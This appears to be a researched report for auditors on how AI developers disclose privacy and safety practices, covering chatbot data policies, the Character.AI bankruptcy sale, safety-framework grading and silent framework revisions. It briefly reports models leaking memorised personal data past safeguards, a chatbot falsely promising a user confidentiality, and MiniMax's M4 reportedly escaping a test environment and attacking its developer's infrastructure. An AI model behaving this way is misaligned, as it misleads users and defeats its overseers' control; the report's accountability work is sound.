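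Consent is one such basis. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data for a business purpose without consent, as long as this doesn't seriously affect people's rights. Every developer in the study whose policies referred to the GDPR relied on legitimate interest.

The same ten criteria apply to both flows, but the questions differ.

| Criterion | Scraped or bought data | What users type, upload or connect |
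|---|---|---|
| Source | Which websites, datasets and brokers supplied it? | Does it include chats, files, voice, connected accounts or data from other products? |
| Legal basis or consent | What legal ground does the developer claim? | Did users agree, or does the developer rely on another ground? |
| Default setting | Does the developer routinely remove personal details? | Is training on chats switched on for a new account? |
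| Notice | How could someone without an account find out? | Does the product tell users before they type? |
| Retention | How long does the developer keep the raw copy? | How long does it keep chats, including deleted and flagged ones? |
| Human review | Do workers read or label it? | Who can read a chat, and for what reason? |
| Children's data | Does the developer filter out information about children? | What is the minimum age, and does the developer train on minors' chats? |
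| Sharing | Who else gets a copy? | Which contractors, advertisers and sister companies receive chats? |
| Deletion | Can someone without an account have their details removed? | Does deleting a chat remove every copy? |
| Trained models | Does removal affect existing models, or only later ones? | Does deletion affect existing models, or only later ones? |

The six developers in the study disclose too little for people to find out whether a developer has, for example, their old forum posts. Five of the six acknowledged training on public web data, but only OpenAI and Meta stated that the pages they crawl may contain personal information. OpenAI gave the most detail, saying that it leaves out pages behind paywalls and on the dark web. Anthropic stated that it trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training data.

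Purchased data is even harder to trace. Developers reveal so little about how they build their models that it is unclear how much data brokers, which collect and sell people's details, influence AI development (Stanford, 2026).

### Twenty-eight documents from six developers

King and colleagues at Stanford studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

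For each company, the team started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to any other document about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the policies shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This produced 28 documents.

The team then coded the documents by hand, labelling each relevant passage by subject. They took most of the labels from the principles in the CCPA and some from the GDPR, and added new ones for practices that neither law describes, such as using chats as training data. A second person reviewed each coder's work. The team didn't use an LLM for the coding because they didn't trust it to be accurate.

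The table gives some of the results. The last column counts how many of eight possible sources of training data each company clearly confirmed or ruled out in its policies. The eight are chats, uploaded documents, uploaded images, chats that people have annotated, user feedback, public web pages, licensed data and data from the company's other products.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Data sources addressed |
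|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | 0 of 8 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 8 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | 7 of 8 |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | 6 of 8 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 8 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 8 |

The study's best-known finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. For Amazon, this is an inference from a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". Its written policies don't mention AI training. The notice is good evidence of what Amazon allows itself to do, though weaker than the plain statements from some of the other companies.

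Across the six companies, 22 of the 48 answers about data sources were missing or ambiguous. Google addressed the most sources. Google and Meta each confirmed using six, more than any other company. A developer with high coverage has explained what it does with people's information, but it may use nearly all of it.

Business customers get better privacy terms than ordinary users. Developers typically don't train on a business customer's data unless the customer opts in, while ordinary users have to find the training setting and turn it off.

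The companies differed most on children. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, although it didn't check ages. Microsoft accepted them but said it didn't train on the chats of those who were signed in. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. King and colleagues concluded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats, because these companies accepted users from age 13 and mentioned no exception for them.

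Only Microsoft listed the details it removes from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Removing them helps, but someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce can still be recognisable.

The article's text and tables don't always match. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out, but the tables list one. The text also describes every developer as keeping some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the tables show three that don't. Amazon accepts 13-year-olds according to the text, but not according to the table. Some of these differences probably arise because careful readers can interpret the same policy in two ways. King and colleagues don't report how often their coders agreed, so individual cells deserve less trust than the overall pattern.

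The CCPA requires a privacy policy to be comprehensive, yet in nearly every case the team found important practices only in secondary documents, such as help pages. They needed six documents for OpenAI. Most companies email their customers about a big change to the main policy but not about a change to a help page. Auditors have to list every document they read, because another auditor who read only the main policy would reach different results. Few users will read all of these documents. Even the leading chatbots' privacy policies take over 20 minutes to read (Cawley, 2026, *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*).

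### Changes since May 2025

Anthropic made the biggest reversal. Until September 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, and since then it has done so unless they opt out. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not.

More recently, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), by a law professor in Grenoble, compared the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, as captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default, so the practice extends beyond the companies in the Stanford study.

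He also reports that at least two of the services let a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button override a user's opt-out for that whole conversation. These services would still get the point on an indicator based only on whether an opt-out exists. Christakis explains in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that Google users who opt out by switching off "Keep Activity" generally lose their saved chats too, so anyone who wants to return to a long conversation has a reason to leave the setting on.

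All five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini had a prominent warning in the product itself telling users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewed chats can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. One developer may keep the scores from its automatic safety checks for seven years. A developer could truthfully state that users can delete their chats without mentioning any of this.

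The newest changes concern advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI personalises the adverts by default and uses past chats to choose them if ChatGPT's memory is on. At the time, all five companies promised in some form not to sell users' data.

OpenAI then issued a new US policy, dated 30 April. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that it was the first in which the company explicitly said it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners to target adverts elsewhere. This sharing doesn't necessarily break a promise not to sell data, because the CCPA distinguishes selling from sharing and gives people the right to opt out of both. But an auditor who read only the no-sale promise would miss the sharing.

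The opt-out also has to be easy to find. In May, a study by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI didn't clearly link their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies (EPIC, *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers*, 2026). OpenAI also continued to spread its disclosures over several documents. In mid-2026, its *EU privacy policy* excluded content from business customers and referred readers elsewhere for information about training.

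The Stanford results account for Anthropic's reversal but not OpenAI's advertising. Christakis left out Microsoft and Meta because their chatbots are embedded in larger products, and he didn't cover Amazon. The Stanford entries for those three companies describe their policies as of May 2025, so an auditor should recheck them before relying on them.

### The claim about two-thirds of AI companies

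In August 2026, Sandle's *Two-thirds of AI companies fail to clearly explain what happens* reported on a much larger survey, in which Cybernews, an online cybersecurity publication, had ranked 500 AI companies in 36 countries by trustworthiness.

Cybernews read the privacy policies of all 500 companies. It found that 63% didn't clearly disclose whether they train models on user data, and 65% didn't clearly state how long they keep it. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* splits the 63% into 42% that didn't mention training on user data and 21% that mentioned it only vaguely. These must be shares of all 500 companies (about 210 and 105), since they add up to 63%, but both this article and Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* present them as shares of the companies that failed to disclose clearly.

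Most of the 500 probably aren't LLM developers. The top ten include Grammarly, Adobe, Salesforce and the meeting assistant Fireflies.ai, and the ranking covers 21 categories, including music tools and interior design. Larger companies had clearer policies. So the 63% gives a business good reason to be cautious before buying a small company's AI tool, but it doesn't describe the few developers whose models many such tools use.

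The overall ranking is a poor guide to privacy. Each company's score, from 0 to 100, combines data privacy, security, organisational transparency and public perception. DesignRush's *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100* reports that public reviews carry 35% of the weight and security 20%, which leaves at most 45% for the other parts, including privacy. The security score depends on whether a company can publicly show a reward scheme for people who find flaws, a recognised certificate and a web page about trust. A company with excellent security would still get a security score of zero if it had none of these.

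Cybernews has some stake in how people see the ranking. Its owner, Mediatech, employs two of the four advisory board members, which makes the board a weak independent check. One of the two, Voldemaras Kadys, is Mediatech's head of security and platform engineering, though Compare the Cloud quotes him only as a board member. These ties aren't evidence that Cybernews favoured any company.

Google's Gemini came first in Cybernews's ranking, and nine of the top ten companies got full marks for data privacy. Yet Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) gave Gemini one of its worst scores for privacy risk. Incogni sells a service that removes people's details from data brokers' lists, so it gains when people worry about privacy. Still, the two results are compatible, because Cybernews graded how clearly a company explains its practices, while Incogni graded how invasive those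 practices are. The Stanford study's results for Google are consistent with both.

### Evidence from outside the policy

A privacy policy mostly sets out what a company allows itself to do. When a developer writes that it "may" train on uploaded files, it could be training on all of them or none. King and colleagues assume that a company does what it reserves the right to do unless it explicitly says otherwise. That is sensible for a cautious user, but an auditor can't record the assumption as a fact about what the developer does.

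Companies can also do more with personal information than their policies suggest. The Stanford team found no definite statement in Meta's policies about training on chats that people had annotated. But contract workers told Business Insider that they reviewed Meta AI conversations and routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw.

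Regulators can go further than journalists because they can demand records. King and colleagues describe three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete the personal data they had trained AI on and the resulting algorithms. These cases are precedents for the last criterion in the table above because they show that an authority can order a company to delete a trained model. But the companies were a photo app developer, a weight-loss business and a pharmacy chain. As of 2025, the commission had taken no action against a large LLM developer over privacy.

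In Europe, authorities have barred Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, from doing business. Clearview had collected pictures of faces without consent, and its legitimate interest didn't outweigh people's rights. LLM developers also rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis, but generating text differs enough from matching faces that the decision doesn't settle whether they can.

After ChatGPT launched, data-protection authorities in many countries opened inquiries into it, and the board that coordinates the EU's authorities set up a taskforce. Christakis cites the taskforce's view that telling users not to share sensitive information is an incomplete response, because it risks shifting the company's responsibility onto them. Gemini's warning is therefore good disclosure but may not satisfy the law. An auditor who uses a regulator's decision as evidence should check whether the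 company appealed, because a court may have reduced or cancelled the penalty.

Researchers can test a model without a regulator's powers. They often give it the opening of a text probably in its training data and check whether it continues word for word. To test for personal data, they look for contact details or other private facts in the output and compare them with the original pages. King and colleagues report that LLMs reproduce personal data, both by accident and under deliberate attack, and that people have repeatedly bypassed developers' safeguards. Christakis mentions a newer study from Stanford and Yale that got leading commercial models to reproduce thousands of words from their training data. That study shows that models still memorise text, but not how often the text is someone's private information.

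A positive result in such a test is strong evidence, especially if the text is long or unusual. If the result is only a short fact, such as the city where someone lives, the model might have inferred it. A negative result is weak evidence because a different prompt might have worked. These tests also can't show whether the developer had a legal basis for using the data.

Another method is to put invented secrets in prompts and check whether anyone later uses them. TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts* describes research by Dragos, which sent about two million such prompts to companies that run AI models for others. Nobody else should have had these secrets, so any later use would reveal a leak. Dragos found that someone had scraped and used some of them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to such companies, dropped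 three of the companies and removed 125 connections from its list of those that promise not to keep data. These companies host models and may not develop them, but auditors could test a developer's promises about users' prompts in much the same way.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Promises about personal information can also fail when a company changes hands. Character.AI let people talk for weeks or months with invented characters and stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The assets it planned to sell included its models, training datasets and users' private conversations, as Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

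Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. They said there were more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The chats for sale included those of 2.1 million minors, Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

The dispute was partly about the wording of the privacy policy. Under US bankruptcy law, a company can't sell personal information in breach of its privacy policy unless the court appoints a privacy ombudsman and then approves the sale. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general replied that the company had promised users it would never sell their data.

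Both could be right about the wording. A company can promise not to sell user data as a business and still reserve the right to transfer all of it to a buyer if the company is acquired. Lawyers would treat these as different transactions, but either way a stranger gets the user's conversations. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it also promised confidentiality: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." An auditor wouldn't count a chatbot's output as a disclosure by the company, but a user may well have believed it.

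At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. By the end of November, the court had ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). By then, 42 attorneys general had objected to a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company with anonymous backers. Constantin reports that it was set up a day before Character.AI picked it as a bidder. The auction was scheduled for 1 December.

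Given this dispute, an auditor could add questions to the "sharing" criterion about whether a developer can transfer chats in a sale or bankruptcy, whether the buyer must keep the developer's earlier promises, and whether users will have time to delete their chats before the transfer. King and colleagues left Character.AI out of their sample because a larger company had already hired away key staff, but a company in that position may be more likely than most to be sold.

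Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built its models and whether the company had a right to the data in them. If Character.AI trained its models on users' chats, a buyer might acquire what the models learned from them even if the court kept the chats themselves out of the sale.

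## Safety: grading safety frameworks and counting published test results

Much of what developers publish about safety describes what they will do in situations that haven't happened yet, such as if their next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers put these promises in a safety framework and their test results in a system card or model card. Auditors have experts grade these documents, compare successive versions of a framework, and count how many models come with any published safety result.

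### Eight criteria

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An early version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the first safety frameworks set conditions for halting work on a model and specified when to test it, typically during training and before and after release. Later audits use longer lists of criteria, and these lists overlap considerably.

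| Criterion | What the developer should disclose | An answer that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Which dangers it tests for, and why it leaves others out | A list with no reasons |
| Thresholds | The test result or ability that triggers stronger safeguards | A promise to act if the risk becomes severe |
| Tests before release | What it tested, when, and the results | Results for an earlier model |
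| Repeatable method | Prompts, tools, and how hard the testers tried | The name of a test and a score |
| Outside testers | Who they were, what access they had, who paid them | A mention of unnamed experts |
| Safeguards | What each one does, and evidence that it works | A list with no results |
| Security of weights | What kind of attacker the protection should stop | A general assurance |
| Conditions for pausing | What would stop training or release, and who decides | A promise to consider a pause |

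Several of these criteria depend on each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for each danger threshold to come with a required standard for safeguards. To use invented numbers, a developer could promise that if its model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, it will halt the release until its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests. An outsider could then check the promise against the system card. The developer should also explain why 99% is enough, which means stating how much risk it is willing to accept.

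### Seven experts grade nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known example of expert grading. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action against the dangers of advanced AI. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, research and safety benchmarks. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

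Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter per domain rather than per indicator, and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

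| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
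| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although one sentence in the full report gives the company a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent drop depends on a difference of 0.02 points.

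The experts' comments on risk assessment are more useful to an auditor than the letter grades. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, which directly tests whether the model helps. Almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing happened relative to its own staff's use of the model, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A reader who sees "external testing before release" in a system card might assume that nobody was using the model yet.

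Outside testers also work under conditions that the company sets. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded terms that required testers with early access to get the company's approval before publishing their findings, and OpenAI had the final say on which excerpts went into its system cards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their testers. An auditor should look for these conditions before giving full marks for outside testing, though they don't make the findings false.

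Only part of the index measures disclosure. The grade for current harms draws on benchmark scores, lawsuits and military work. Even the information-sharing domain includes an indicator for whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could disclose everything about its models and still disagree with that policy. Companies also get credit in this domain for answering the institute's own questionnaire. For a disclosure audit, the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are a better guide than the overall grade.

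Several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Their views probably affect the existential safety grades most. In that category, the experts judged whether companies have a credible plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company got above a D+. The panel's views matter less for a question such as whether a company has published a framework.

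Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. It releases its models' weights, so its business customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to indicators about safeguards in the developer's own products, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework, since the company promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among six companies that made this promise and hadn't kept it.

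In June the panel found that DeepSeek had no framework either. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The F for DeepSeek's framework is therefore out of date, though the new policy might not earn a good grade.

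The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. If four experts graded a domain, an average of C could mean four Cs, or two As and two Fs. The experts' unsigned comments show different priorities. Two reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another thought the whole industry defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never explained how it chose them.

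### Sixty-five criteria for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, from the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve developers' safety frameworks in far more detail. They excluded all other documents, including system cards and research papers. They applied 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each on a scale with a few fixed steps from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

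Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Abu Dhabi company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' answers to each question.

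| Group | Median | Highest company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and security | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance of risk | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The combined score across all four groups is 54%, three times the median of 18%. This is the study's most practical result because a developer can't easily dismiss a promise that a competitor has already made as unrealistic for a young field, as it could with nuclear-industry standards.

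Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, usually including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few explain why they leave others out. Cohere does, explicitly rejecting radiological and nuclear risks because it says the research on them isn't mature enough. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of danger that nobody has thought of yet. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they use words like "severe" without defining them.

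The grading of frameworks could be more independent. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed the results. This review checks for consistency but doesn't measure how often two people scoring separately would agree. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can rescore G42 themselves.

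Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a Future of Life Institute grade for their framework. They rank in the same order in both audits, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. SaferAI's scores for those two differ by one percentage point. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta for describing concrete catastrophe scenarios and mark Google DeepMind down for wording that leaves it free to decide later. The agreement between the audits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence.

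The audits differ much more on how good the frameworks are. The graders used different standards and read different versions of the frameworks, so a B- for Anthropic and a score of 34% mean little without the standard behind each.

### Good documents and weak practice

Stelling and colleagues grade whether a safety framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good, so a developer can score well with a framework that protects nobody. It could define its danger thresholds precisely but set them so high that a model would do harm before reaching them. It could also promise an outside audit and hire someone who knows little about the subject. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect either problem.

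The developer could also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. An auditor who read only the August document would have found nothing inconsistent with Grok 4's release.

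Conversely, a developer with careful staff and strict internal rules will get a low score if it publishes little about them, perhaps because a detailed promise gives someone grounds to sue. Both audits have to rely on documents as written. The Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

Some weaknesses are visible in the documents themselves. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses a threshold, so the threshold does little more than describe the model.

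### Changes that nobody announced

A grade describes a framework on one day, but developers revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines those revisions. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 files in all, and any explanations the developers published for their revisions. Nine of the files had replaced an earlier one under the same name or address without a new version number, and two of those nine had substantive changes.

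Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions of their safety frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 separate commitments. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, rewording a sentence is material if it replaces "will" with "may", but not if the sentence keeps the same force.

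He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn of each change. Suppose a developer drops a promise to hire outside testers. If it reports the removal in its changelog, the change is announced. If it reports only an update to the rules on outside testing, the change is partially announced. If it doesn't mention the subject, the change is silent. He counted partially announced changes as silent in the strict count but not in the lenient one.

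| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict count | Silent, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
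| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

In these eight revisions, 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) were silent by the strict count and 118 (30%) by the lenient one. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives no figure to measure against. The company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI added a footnote saying that smaller or adapted versions of a model below its "High" danger level ordinarily need no extra safety measures. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the footnote.

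The study's headline about direction is based only on changes to existing commitments. Of those 306 changes, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Including the 173 commitments that developers added lowers the share to a little under half. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 11, and the institute's panel raised the company's overall grade.

Weakened commitments were also more likely to go unannounced than strengthened ones on the strict count (70% versus 52%), but the rates were almost the same on the lenient count (33% versus 30%). So developers tend to mention the subject when they weaken a commitment, but they are less likely to say which way it changed than when they strengthen one. Zhu doesn't claim that the omissions were deliberate. People who write changelogs may emphasize what they added because they are prouder of it.

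These judgments are hard to make consistently. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and further runs of Claude models checked the results. No second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and their agreement on the three-way choice fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They matched him 94% of the time on the simpler question of whether the account pointed to a change at all. The lenient figure of 30% is therefore more reliable than the strict 64%.

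California's law requires large developers to publish their reasons for a material change, but not to list every changed commitment. The strict silent share was 60% in the three revisions before that law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign yet that it has made changelogs more complete. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, or publish a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked.

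### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute describes what remains as a commitment to consider a pause that depends on what competitors do.

*Silent Revision* classes this removal as announced, and Anthropic's published account explains at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines for its revisions, but it didn't publish one for this revision, its largest. By the strict count, 58 of the 86 material changes were silent, and the account didn't point to 27 of them at all. Someone who read the announcement would have learned of the most important change but not, for example, that Anthropic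 had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without connecting the two.

An audit that checks only for disclosure would find little to object to in how Anthropic handled the pause, but an audit of the framework's content would find more. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though Anthropic still got the highest framework grade of the nine companies. Its 34% from SaferAI is for version 2.2, which still had the commitment.

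Google DeepMind and Meta have also backed away from earlier pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI did list this clause in its changelog. Such clauses can be defended on the grounds that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, while some object that if every company's safeguards depend on its competitors', one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

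Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to pause, provided that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. Neither has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. An auditor therefore couldn't give either proposal the point for the last criterion in the table at the start of this section.

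### Counting the models that came with a test result

Grading takes experts and time, so it usually covers one framework or flagship model per company. Checking whether developers published safety test results is much simpler and can cover many more models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, did this for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. The models came from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

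For 31 of the models (3.6%), SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. Nine of these results (1.1% of all models) were available at or before launch, and the other 22 became available only after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result that it could match to a specific model.

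This design requires little judgment from graders, and anyone with the list of models could repeat it. It can show that these companies rarely published safety results, but not that they rarely tested, because a company may test a model without publishing the results. It also counts a single benchmark score the same as a long report by outside testers.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a model. If a developer publishes full results for a large model and releases nine smaller versions without any, its rate is 10%, even though most of its customers may use the large one. The smaller versions need their own tests because shrinking or adapting a model can change its behavior, but few people would consider any of the nine omissions as serious as a missing result for the large model. Pooling nearly six years of data also hides any recent improvement, and the count ended before DeepSeek's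 new policy.

Other organisations publish safety test results that a count of developers' disclosures would miss. A Chinese research institute, CAICT, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026 and planned to publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These tests help the public, but developers shouldn't get credit for disclosures that others made.

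Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for American developers, so we can't conclude from the 3.6% that Chinese companies are worse. The closest evidence is in the general index by Wan and colleagues, which covers one flagship model per company. Three of its nine American companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published results on risks at release, and neither of its two Chinese companies did. That suggests a real difference, but the American figure would probably be much lower than three in nine if it counted every small and specialised model.

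### Details that could help an attacker

Developers argue that full disclosure would help people who want to misuse their models. Some information plainly would, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard, the exact threshold that triggers a monitoring system's alarm, or an unfixed software flaw that a model has found. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and publishing them in a system card would have been reckless.

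This conflicts with the requirement that test methods be detailed enough to repeat. An outsider who wants to confirm that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon needs the testers' questions, but good questions may reveal dangerous information. A developer can reasonably withhold them and lose the point for repeatability.

But the argument justifies withholding much less than developers withhold. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the date of a test, the names of the outside testers, who paid them, or whether the company's leaders can overrule its safety staff. The success rate of attacks on a safeguard is a harder case, because attackers could use it to decide where to concentrate their efforts. But a hospital or a bank could also use it to learn that the safeguard fails, say, one time in five. A developer could publish the overall rate and leave out which attacks worked.

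MiniMax has shown that a company can disclose an alarming result without explaining how to reproduce it. According to Ma, the company reported that its M4 model could break modern cryptographic schemes, escape from a closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. It also disclosed that it had strengthened its security in response. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and offered them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions.

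The company normally decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it also has an incentive to cut embarrassing passages. The testing terms recorded by the Future of Life Institute allowed redaction of confidential information, which can include far more than attack methods. One remedy is to let an outside reviewer read the full version and report whether the cuts were justified, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

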